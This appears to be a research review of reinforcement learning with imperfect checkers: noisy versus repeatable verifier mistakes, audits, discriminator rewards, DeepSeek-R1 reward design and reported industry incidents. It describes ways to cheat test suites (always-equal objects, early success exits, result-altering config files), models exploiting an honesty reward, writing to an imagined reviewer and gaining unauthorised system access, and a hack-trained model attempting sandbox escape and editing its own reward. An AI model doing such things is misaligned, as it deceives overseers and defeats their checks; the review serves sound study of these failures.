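Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. The trainer ran each program against the tests and flipped the verdict at random with set probabilities. They used GRPO with eight answers per group and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and trained five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

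| J | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the model's answers grew too long and were cut off. The training software scores such answers 0 even when they might have been correct, which would lower J further.

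In the two settings with J = 0.3, passing wrong answers did more harm than failing correct ones, so the harm doesn't depend on J alone. Rad and colleagues connect this to their prediction for the end of training, but that prediction implies that failing correct answers does more harm. Under it, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² if the checker never fails a correct answer, and only as 1/t if it sometimes does. The main equation explains the result better. At a success rate of 13%, it gives a learning speed of 52% of normal when the checker fails 70% of correct answers and 23% when it passes 70% of wrong ones.

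At the last step, the runs with J = 0.7 were still 2.2 points behind those with a perfect checker, so the experiment does not show that noisy and clean training end in the same place. Rad and colleagues say their runs were too short to settle the question, so the "fate" half of the theory rests on the mathematics.

### Does noise change where training ends?

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that random mistakes lead to a strictly worse final model, however long training lasts. It represents the checker in the same way, with the same J and σ, and also concludes that training still improves on the starting model while J is positive.

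The difference is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rad and colleagues set its weight β to zero in their main result, and El Mansouri and colleagues keep it fixed above zero. If b₀ is the starting model's share of wrong answers, the share after each round of exact optimisation satisfies

$$\frac{b_{k+1}}{1-b_{k+1}} = \frac{b_0}{1-b_0}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{J}{\beta\,\sigma(b_k)}\right)$$

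The reward makes wrong answers less likely, while the penalty pulls the model back towards where it began. Random mistakes weaken only the reward's effect, so the balance point moves towards the starting model. As β shrinks to zero, the exponential vanishes for any positive J, and the noisy and clean end points coincide. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion later in their analysis, where they add a penalty and find a balance point that depends on J, so the two theorems are compatible.

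The size of the effect depends heavily on β. With the checker from the example above and a model that starts with half its answers correct, the formula gives a final error rate of 15% at β = 1, compared with practically zero for a perfect checker. At β = 0.01, the value El Mansouri and colleagues used in training, the final error rate is practically zero for both checkers.

But their experiments found large drops in accuracy. The table shows accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO when the trainer randomly passed 10% of wrong answers and failed 20% of correct ones, which again gives J = 0.7.

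| Model and test | Perfect checker | With mistakes | With mistakes, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.33 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.69 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.93 | 39.70 | 43.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.76 | 51.01 | 51.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.24 | 39.49 | 45.16 |

The theorem probably doesn't explain losses this large at such a small penalty. Slower learning within a fixed training budget is more plausible, perhaps together with worse generalisation to the test questions. The losses range from 2 to 13 points at the same J, so J doesn't predict how many points a given model will lose.

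### Correcting for known error rates

The last column of the table uses a correction that El Mansouri and colleagues adapted from research on mislabelled data. If the trainer knows both error rates, it can replace each verdict r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \delta_+}{J}$$

With δ₊ = 0.2 and δ₋ = 0.1, a pass becomes +1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0, as they would with a perfect checker.

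This alone has no effect under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore subtract the variance that the mistakes add to estimate the standard deviation that error-free verdicts would have had, and divide by that instead.

Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. It helped in all 16 of the main comparisons with planted mistakes and in 11 of 12 shorter runs that varied the clipping, so the benefit is probably real, but the reason is less clear. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, largely cancels a constant change in the size of the gradient, so the correction mostly increases the weight of the reward relative to the drift penalty. At J = 0.7, uncorrected training with a 30% smaller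 penalty should therefore behave almost the same, but El Mansouri and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The experiments also used a fixed random seed, and one result hints at how much accuracy can vary between runs. Because of the cancellation just described, applying the correction under GRPO without the new standard deviation should leave training unchanged, but in one comparison accuracy fell from 76.47% to 72.82%. El Mansouri and colleagues take this as evidence that both parts of the correction are needed. The drop looks more like chance or a detail of the implementation, and many of the reported gains are smaller.

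They also tried the method on existing reward models, counting positive scores as passes and negative scores as fails. They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training questions, after corrupting half of the correct answers. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, passed 2% of the wrong answers and failed 39% of the correct ones. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming.

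The method assumes random mistakes, but a reward model's mistakes are largely repeatable. El Mansouri and colleagues themselves mention judges that pass a wrong solution because it contains a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step." A model that learns to write that phrase earns the corrected reward for a pass every time, because the correction uses two average error rates, which can't show which passes are undeserved.

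### When mistakes repeat

When a checker's mistakes are repeatable, J depends on the model as well as the checker. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and exactly one kind of wrong answer, which at first makes up 5% of the model's wrong answers. J is then 0.95. If training makes this kind more common until it accounts for all the wrong answers, J falls to zero, even though the checker hasn't changed.

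Rad and colleagues note that the checker's error rates may drift as the model changes, but in their theory every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. When the theory includes many different wrong answers, they become more evenly spread as they become less common. A checker that repeatedly makes the same mistake has the opposite effect, because it rewards one particular kind of wrong answer.

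Moya and colleagues study this case for a checker that passes all correct answers and a fixed set of wrong ones, which they call hacks. With p again for the share of answers accepted and q for the hacked share of those, correct answers become rarer while the reward rises whenever

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The left side is the loss of correct answers as hacks make up a larger share of the accepted answers, and the right side is the gain from accepting more answers.

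Whether the shift happens depends on how the model learns each behaviour. Let s_G be the average direction in parameter space that makes correct answers more likely, and s_H the same for hacks. Plain training on the reward moves the parameters along the gradient g, and the odds of a hack among accepted answers change as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = (s_H - s_G)\cdot g, \qquad g = p\,\big[(1-q)\,s_G + q\,s_H\big]$$

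In the simplest case, where the two directions are equally long and at right angles, the hacked share grows exactly when hacks make up more than half of the accepted answers. If the hack is easier to learn, so that s_H is three times as long as s_G, the threshold drops to 10%.

Moya and colleagues separate two effects in the general equation, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias always favours hacks and becomes stronger as they spread. Leakage occurs when learning to tell correct answers from rejected ones also moves the model towards or away from hacks. Because leakage can oppose hack bias, a model may unlearn a hack while it is rare but shift towards it once it is common.

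In a small simulated problem, training started with hacked shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. Correct answers increased throughout at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. The reward rose in all three cases.

### A language model that learned the wrong half

The same reversal occurred in a language model. Moya and colleagues asked Qwen2-0.5B to convert six digits into a string of 12 using a table of replacements. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose beginning was wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds with 320 sampled answers in total.

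Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. A second starting mixture gave a similar result, with correct answers falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

When a checker's mistakes are repeatable, J can fall during training, so its starting value does not reliably predict whether the model will improve. Before GRPO, the checker passed all the correct answers and 56% of the wrong ones, so J was 0.44. If those mistakes had been random, they should have slowed the improvement without reversing it. By the end, the checker was passing over 99% of the model's wrong answers, and J was close to zero.

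Hacks made up 56% of accepted answers at the start, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a common exploit, but not whether training would find a rare one.

### What audits add

Two related results accompany Moya and colleagues' proof that training logs cannot reveal hacks. The first is that a monitor cannot reliably tell which accepted answers are wrong, even if it knows that some are. For any accepted answer, the logs are consistent with a possible truth under which the monitor is wrong at least half the time.

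The second result concerns prevention. Suppose the checker accepts answers of types A and B, only one of which is correct. The logs are the same whichever type is correct, so an adjustment that makes A rarer reduces hacks if B is correct but reduces correct answers if A is. No method that relies only on the logs can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This includes general-purpose restraints on training, such as penalties on large gradients. The proofs assume that nobody has other information about correctness, but a person who reads the answers usually does.

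An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which direction of parameter change makes hacks more likely, then move the parameters the opposite way. That alone could also suppress correct answers, because the model produces both with the same parameters. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would slow the growth of the acceptance rate. The acceptance rate then grows as fast as usual, so any fall in hacks must come with a rise in correct answers.

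The table gives average results on new prompts for the digit task. "Simple" corrections skip the step that protects acceptance.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Protected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Protected correction, one in four audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
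| Simple correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple correction, one in four audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing one in four accepted answers preserved nearly all the benefit of auditing every one, and took an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. By the end of the runs, the simple correction did at least as well as the protected one. Protection mainly helped early on. After five rounds of full auditing, 85.0% of answers were correct with protection and 65.6% without it.

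So few audits were enough because the hack was common and every audit was accurate. If only one accepted answer in a thousand were a hack, 72 random audits would have about a 7% chance of including any hacks.

### Gaps shared between prompts

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues show that whether a repeatable mistake grows during training depends partly on how many prompts have the same gap. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the model's exact probability for every answer at every step.

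For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number. In one version, every prompt had a different wrong number. In another, all 64 prompts shared the same one, and other versions fell in between. In every version, the checker accepted one of the 99 possible wrong answers to each prompt. By that count, δ₊ is about 0.01 and J is 0.99.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training with GRPO, that share was about 10 percentage points lower when the checker accepted each wrong number on only one prompt, and 66 points higher when it accepted the same wrong number on every prompt. Hacking began to increase once the checker accepted the same wrong number on roughly a quarter of the prompts.

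This happens because all prompts train the same parameters. When the answer "37" is rewarded on one prompt, the model becomes slightly more likely to write "37" on other prompts too, and when it is rejected, the model becomes less likely to. Training on the other 63 prompts therefore counteracts a wrong answer that passes on only one, but not a wrong answer that passes on all of them. Li and colleagues confirmed this by giving every prompt its own copy of the model. The number of prompts sharing a gap then made almost no difference.

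The point at which suppression turns into growth depends on the training method. With exact gradients and the learning rate chosen by the paper's rule, 16% of accepted answers were wrong on average when all prompts shared the gap, and hacking in the median run ended below its starting level. At three times that learning rate, hacking increased by 60 points on average and rose in all ten runs. A shared gap also adds little if the model rarely gives the wrong answer that fits it.

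Counting a checker's mistakes can therefore be a misleading way to decide which to fix. Li and colleagues planted both kinds of gap in one checker and compared two repairs that removed equally many mistakes. The model's accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared gap and 90.9% after removing the scattered ones. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. The reward stayed at 0.973 or above in all these runs, so monitoring it would not have revealed the lower accuracy.

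A penalty for drifting from the starting model is another defence with drawbacks. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty keeps the starting model's proportion of hacks among the accepted answers to each prompt. Li and colleagues found that a strong penalty came close to this. When each gap affected only one prompt, training without the penalty would have removed most of the hacks. Adding the penalty in that case lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

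The model is tiny, and the researchers deliberately taught it the wrong answers during earlier training. A shared exploit in a real language model is a type of mistake rather than a single repeated number, and nobody has yet measured this kind of sharing in real language models.

### Do the two kinds of mistake explain other results?

Other experiments on faulty checkers seem to give conflicting results about whether mistakes matter. Separating random mistakes from repeatable ones resolves much of the conflict, but not all of it.

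Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) has the most reassuring result. According to Li and colleagues, mistakes at rates of up to 20% left the score on validation problems within one point of clean training. They describe these mistakes as noise, which suggests they were random. If the checker erred on 20% of both right and wrong answers, J would be 0.6, and the theory predicts slower progress towards the same goal. Randomness explains why the model kept improving, but not why it lost so little even though El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of up to 13 points at a higher J.

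Helff and colleagues' checker for rules about trains made a repeatable mistake, accepting a bare list of labels in place of a rule on every problem of this kind. Training should make models exploit such a mistake more often, and Moya and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models trained against such checkers often list labels instead of finding the rule. But GPT-5-mini submitted such lists only at medium and high reasoning effort, so the mistake alone doesn't determine how often a model exploits it.

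*Countdown-Code* points to the same limit. The checker's mistakes were repeatable, and changing the target works on any set of numbers, yet most of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly ignored the loophole. Li and colleagues report that, in the same study, reinforcement learning amplified hacking when earlier training had included a small amount of it. Both results make sense if training can strengthen only what a model already does sometimes. Rad and colleagues' equation has the same property for correct answers, since a behaviour with zero probability never appears in a group and so never earns a reward.

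Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on programming tests with natural gaps to training on strengthened versions of the same tests, with the analysis fixed in advance. According to Li and colleagues, the trained model's wrong programs were ones the starting model already wrote, and accepted errors did not become more common within individual tasks. The tests' mistakes were repeatable, because a test suite that misses a case misses it every time, so these results are harder to explain by repeatability alone.

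Li and colleagues hypothesize that the gaps in Zhang's tests differed from task to task, so no single trick worked on many tasks. This only partly fits their multiplication experiment, where scattered gaps led to less hacking than before training, while Zhang found about as much as before. They suggest testing the hypothesis on the answers that Zhang released.

### Two values do not close a gap

In all these experiments with repeatable mistakes, the reward was either 0 or 1. With only two values, a model can't earn more through small differences in tone or length unless they change the verdict. But a wrong answer that the checker passes still earns as much as a correct one, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the correct answer, and the model may learn whichever behaviour is easier.

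Adding a continuous score can make a checker's pass/fail reward harder to hack. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell human-written answers from the model's own. They multiplied the checker's verdict by the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a person had written the answer. Failing answers still earned 0, but accepted answers could earn different amounts. The discriminator kept training alongside the model, so it got better at recognising a trick as the trick became more common.

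On *Countdown-Code* with its faulty checker, training on the pass/fail reward alone collapsed into hacking. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with very little hacking. The discriminator's score, like the graded score in *H²R*, counts only for answers that pass, so it doesn't help when every answer fails. It can distinguish an honest solution from one that edits the target when both pass.

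Moya and colleagues show that the checker's verdicts lack outside evidence of what a proper solution looks like, and the human examples provide some. That evidence is indirect, and a hack that resembled human work would still earn a high reward. A pass/fail reward with the same gap doesn't protect even against hacks that look nothing like human work.

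## What developers of large models report

Most of the experiments above used smaller models and shorter training runs than developers do, so developers' reports can show whether models hack rule-based rewards at scale. DeepSeek explained its choice of rewards in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1*.

### Rules for reasoning

DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, with rewards computed only by rules. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models to score whole answers or single steps, because it had observed that models tend to hack them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

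This reward gives partial credit. If each part is worth 1, a wrong answer with the right tags earns 1, and a correct answer with the right tags earns 2. Like the layout points in the dithering experiments, the points for tags stop mattering once every answer has them.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, in roughly eight days on 512 graphics processors. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 and from about 55% to 90% on the hardest problems in MATH. These starting rates help explain why the coarse reward worked. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 93% of its groups of 16 answers contain both passes and failures. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run with a finer reward, so it is unclear whether one would have been faster. Accuracy also jumped around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so the reward was not the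 only influence on learning speed.

The reliability of the rules depended on the tests they used. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two contest sites that don't publish their test cases, and had an older model write programs to generate tests. It used correct submissions to throw out invalid tests, then kept tests that incorrect submissions failed. The tests were therefore chosen to catch mistakes that earlier programmers had made. A model in training may make different mistakes, which the tests won't necessarily catch.

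### Reward models for the last 400 steps

DeepSeek's second model, R1, also had to handle requests such as creative writing, where no rule can check the answer. DeepSeek trained two reward models for these. For the helpfulness model, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. It kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. It trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer marked safe or unsafe.

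Despite these precautions, DeepSeek saw the helpfulness reward rise while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. It then limited how long the model trained on such rewards, using the reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's training with rule-based rewards lasted 26 times as long as those 400 steps.

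The falling Codeforces score is indirect evidence of hacking, because the helpfulness model doesn't score contest programs and training on general requests might reduce programming skill even with a perfect reward. Human ratings of the general answers would have been a more direct test.

The short exposure to reward models seems to have been safe. During the final stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, though the 1,300 steps without reward models may account for the programming gain. The score on ArenaHard, another benchmark that uses a language model as judge, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. That gain is less impressive because DeepSeek had collected its preference pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward model may have trained R1 to give answers that this kind of judge scores highly.

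*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, explains that rule-based rewards come first because they build up fragile reasoning skills safely, and that preference rewards become feasible only once those skills are solid. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of one successful recipe. Testing it would require a second training run with the reward models present from the start.

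DeepSeek also tested its graded reward for language consistency, which increases with the share of words in the intended language, by training a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding it kept consistency stable and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek kept the reward because readers prefer the output, which is easier to read. The test gave no sign that the reward sped up learning.

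A learned judge did influence R1's reasoning in one way, by filtering some of the answers the model was trained to imitate. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 of these reasoning answers between the two stages of reinforcement learning. Where rules couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. Filtering answers once gives a model much less opportunity to adapt to a judge's mistakes than thousands of updates against that judge would.

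Other developers may now rely more heavily on model judges. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* reports one outside commentator's impression that laboratories routinely have models grade answers against model-written rubrics. The commentator argues that recent models have become much better at software design, apparently through more reinforcement learning, and that ordinary tests don't reward good design, so some other score may be involved. This is a guess about undisclosed methods, but if it is right, "verifiable rewards" at the largest laboratories are no longer mainly pass/fail.

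### Hacking in production training

The US standards agency NIST notes that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking as they use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. NIST also says that developers describe efforts to detect and prevent reward hacking in training on coding tasks.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes three ways to cheat a test suite, all taken from earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues. A program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it matches every expected output. It can exit with a success code before the tests check anything. Or it can add a configuration file that changes the recorded test results. Each trick works on many problems, as did the kind of shared gap that grew most in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. The researchers opened these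 loopholes on purpose and removed problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try, so the frequency of cheating in their runs is weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary training.

Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after unplanned incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes them to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

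According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a Spanish report on the statement, Anthropic noticed odd behaviour in February 2026 while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote comments to a "reviewer" even on tasks that had none. It also exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty, raising its score by piling up warnings and qualifications. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

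The honesty reward resembles the preference for hedging that Viswanathan and colleagues planted in their experiment, except that here the preference was unintentional. Judging honesty probably takes a model rather than a fixed rule, so this incident fits DeepSeek's warning about learned rewards and doesn't show that a rule failed.

The other problems Anthropic found are more relevant to rule-based checks. By spring 2026 it was creating training environments (tasks together with their software and checkers) faster than it could review them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. More than 10% of the environments had a fault. Xataka adds that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings of real problems as false alarms.

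The faults behind that 10% included broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking, according to a Japanese report, ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), so the figure is not a rate of hacking. A broken task might fail every answer, which wastes computation but doesn't reward cheating. A single loophole might be exploited thousands of times or never.

These repairs also took time. Anthropic lost three days of training to the rollback and about a month of changes to its environments. A plot of accuracy against training steps would show neither delay, but either could outweigh the time saved by a reward that lets a model learn in somewhat fewer steps.

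To learn how faulty environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments where it had found reward hacking or judged it possible. ITmedia reports that in simulations this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack outside infrastructure and alter its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparable behavior.

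*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), an essay on the same experiment, describes the model as no worse than an ordinary Claude on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, the model refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it would go along with such requests if the prompt said that it was being graded and the grader was clearly visible.

The experiment is the closest to a controlled comparison that a developer has described, and it shows that training in environments with loopholes can produce worse behaviour than the original cheating. Anthropic chose the environments for their faults, so the effect should be smaller in a normal training mixture. The experiment also varied the quality of the environments rather than how finely they scored answers, so it provides no evidence on whether to use pass/fail or graded rewards.

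In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's safety report on that model. Google monitors the model's reasoning and actions for misbehaviour and uses the findings to repair training environments. It avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal because it wants the model's reasoning to remain informative. More generally, if a monitor contributes to the reward, the model can learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes. Google and Anthropic have both concentrated on closing loopholes, which reduces the reward from cheating without giving the model a new score to pursue.

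### How often models cheat

Anthropic already listed reward hacking among the risks it tested before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Most public figures on cheating come from tests of finished models or audits of benchmarks, not from training. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, collects several:

| Source of the figure | Figure | What it counts |
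|---|---|---|
| METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models | up to 100% | attempts with reward hacking on certain research tasks, by models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 59.4% | audited problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, that had flawed tests |
| University of California, Berkeley | 100% on six of eight benchmarks | the score of an agent built to cheat, which solved no tasks |

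METR's figure comes from tasks where the model could see the scoring function. The models inspected the running program or replaced parts of the grader, so a visible scorer can make cheating the usual result. The rate should not be applied to tasks with a hidden scorer.

The other two figures describe checkers more than models. A flawed test may reject correct programs instead of accepting wrong ones, and the problems OpenAI audited may not be typical of the whole benchmark. The Berkeley agent shows what a system designed to cheat can do. Buntz mentions one case in which a model did something similar unprompted. When Mythos Preview couldn't solve a task directly, it wrote a self-erasing exploit that gave it extra privileges on the computer.

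Together with Anthropic's account, these cases show that checks based on fixed rules have loopholes in practice, and that capable models use them without being told to cheat. The strong claim that such rewards can't be hacked is therefore false for large models as well as in small experiments.

The figures can't show how much cheating a different reward would have caused, because a released model's behaviour reflects its original training, its environments, later safety training and any fixes made along the way. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with pass/fail scores and once with graded ones, and count the hacks in each run. No developer appears to have published such a comparison. Developers also choose which incidents to disclose, so Anthropic's longer list may reflect a more thorough search or more openness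 rather than more cheating by its models.

### Advice from smaller runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) draws on runs with one or a few GPUs to recommend graded rewards. Verma advises first training the model on worked examples, then adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero. If the model starts to hack a reward with several parts, Verma advises making the other parts depend on correctness.

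A model can get zero reward even when the task isn't too hard for it. Verma first checks whether rewards differ within a group, whether the program that extracts the final answer works, and how the format reward behaves. If the extractor is broken, a model that often solves the task can still score zero every time. Partial credit would then restart training, but the checker would still reject correct answers.

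The main example is an agent that answers questions with a search tool. Its progress stalled under a single reward. Verma got it improving again with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, and two algorithm changes, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. The improvement therefore can't be attributed to the finer reward alone.

Verma next gave the agent a reward with five components, and the agent hacked their sum. In one of the book's runs, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. To see how a sum allows this, suppose that each of five components is worth up to 0.2 and only one measures correctness. A wrong answer with full marks on the other four earns 0.8, while a correct answer with half marks on those four earns 0.6, so training favours the wrong answer.

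Verma addresses this with a gate that makes the other components depend on correctness. In the example, a strict gate would cut the wrong answer's reward to 0 and leave the correct answer's at 0.6. As with *H²R*, a strict gate also removes the signal from groups in which every answer is wrong. A gate that uses a graded measure of correctness, such as F1, can keep some of that signal, but it also keeps any loopholes in that measure.

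The survey by Yang and colleagues presents auxiliary rewards as a way to strengthen the weak signal from a single score at the end of an answer. It attributes reward hacking to specified rewards that leave a shortcut open. Together, these points suggest that each new component gives the model something more to exploit, as in Verma's five-part reward.

A reward with fewer components isn't always safer. Verma found that training collapsed with F1 as the only reward but not with a reward that had several parts, and that without rewards for behaviour the agent made far too many tool calls. Adding a component can close one loophole and open another. The most important factor seems to be whether the agent can get the extra points with a wrong answer.

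Unlike the reward dithering experiments, Verma looked for exploits, by auditing the agent's behaviour and logging the separate rewards. The measurements are less reliable. One ranking based on 36 test questions changed when Verma extended the test to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about eight percentage points with 36 questions and two with 500, so a small test can easily lead to the wrong choice of reward. Verma also devotes a chapter to the limits of single-seed runs.

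When a model with 14 billion parameters trained stably on bugs in full software repositories but didn't learn to fix them, Verma concluded that the task was too hard for the model. Instead of adding partial credit, Verma switched to on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides the smaller one on the smaller one's own answers. Verma cites a report from the Qwen team that this method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation of reinforcement learning. The book also cites DAPO, which beat R1-Zero on AIME in half the steps by changing the training algorithm. Both speed-ups are at least as large as most of those reported for graded rewards, and neither required partial credit from a checker.
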